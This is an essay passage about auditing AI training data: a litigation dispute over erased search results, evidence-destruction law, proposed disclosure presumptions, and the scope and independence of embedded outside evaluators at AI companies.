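In the other dispute, OpenAI let lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers search its training data on machines it provided. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. Without that provenance information, the lawyers said, they could no longer use the material to show where OpenAI had used their clients' articles to build its models. They did not accuse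 OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately, and OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the publishers had requested.

American courts can punish a party that destroys electronic evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. If the party meant to keep the evidence from its opponent, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. This discourages companies from deleting training logs once a dispute is likely, but it does not penalise a company for never creating them.

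Lawmakers could change the incentive by putting companies without records at a legal disadvantage. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has called on governments to make developers disclose training data so that rights holders can prove unauthorised use in court, and to add a legal presumption. If a court presumed that a company had used a disputed work unless it could show otherwise, the company could defend itself with a complete manifest. The presumption would need limits, since a small developer that downloaded a public dataset in good faith may be unable to reconstruct the dataset's history. A law could also require companies to keep records but restrict the use of those records in damages claims, although copyright holders would have good reason to object.

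### Who gets to look

In a criminal case, the people who keep the evidence know that the opposing side may test it. People from different organisations handled the samples at the Hinton laboratory, so investigators could compare their paperwork. An AI company, by contrast, may collect the data, write the log, train the model and decide who sees the results. If its log is wrong, there may be no other records to check it against.

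AI companies have recently given more outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

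These arrangements don't guarantee access to training data. A large company may restrict its own employees' access to a corpus, so "employee-like" access might not include it. OpenAI's assessors can examine only what their scope covers. We should not assume that any of them has checked a manifest against a training log. This check would be a natural addition, particularly for Goodfire, which has already traced behaviour to individual training examples in public data.

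An embedded assessor is also less independent than an opponent in court. The company chooses the assessors and agrees to the terms, while a defendant can challenge police evidence without the police's permission. The AI Office has more independence because a company must answer its formal requests. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and an engineer who knew about the phrasebook could use one of them. But the office is unlikely to investigate one translation skill on a linguist's behalf.

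She could still get a useful answer without seeing the corpus herself by giving an assessor the schoolteacher's text, the five addresses and a list of words in the language. The assessor could search the stored data, including rejected pages and synthetic exercises, and report which versions the company trained on, how many times and at which steps. The company would reveal nothing about the rest of its data. The result would not be worth much unless the assessor chose the search method, had access to the whole dataset, and was free to publish that the company's records were too poor to support an answer.
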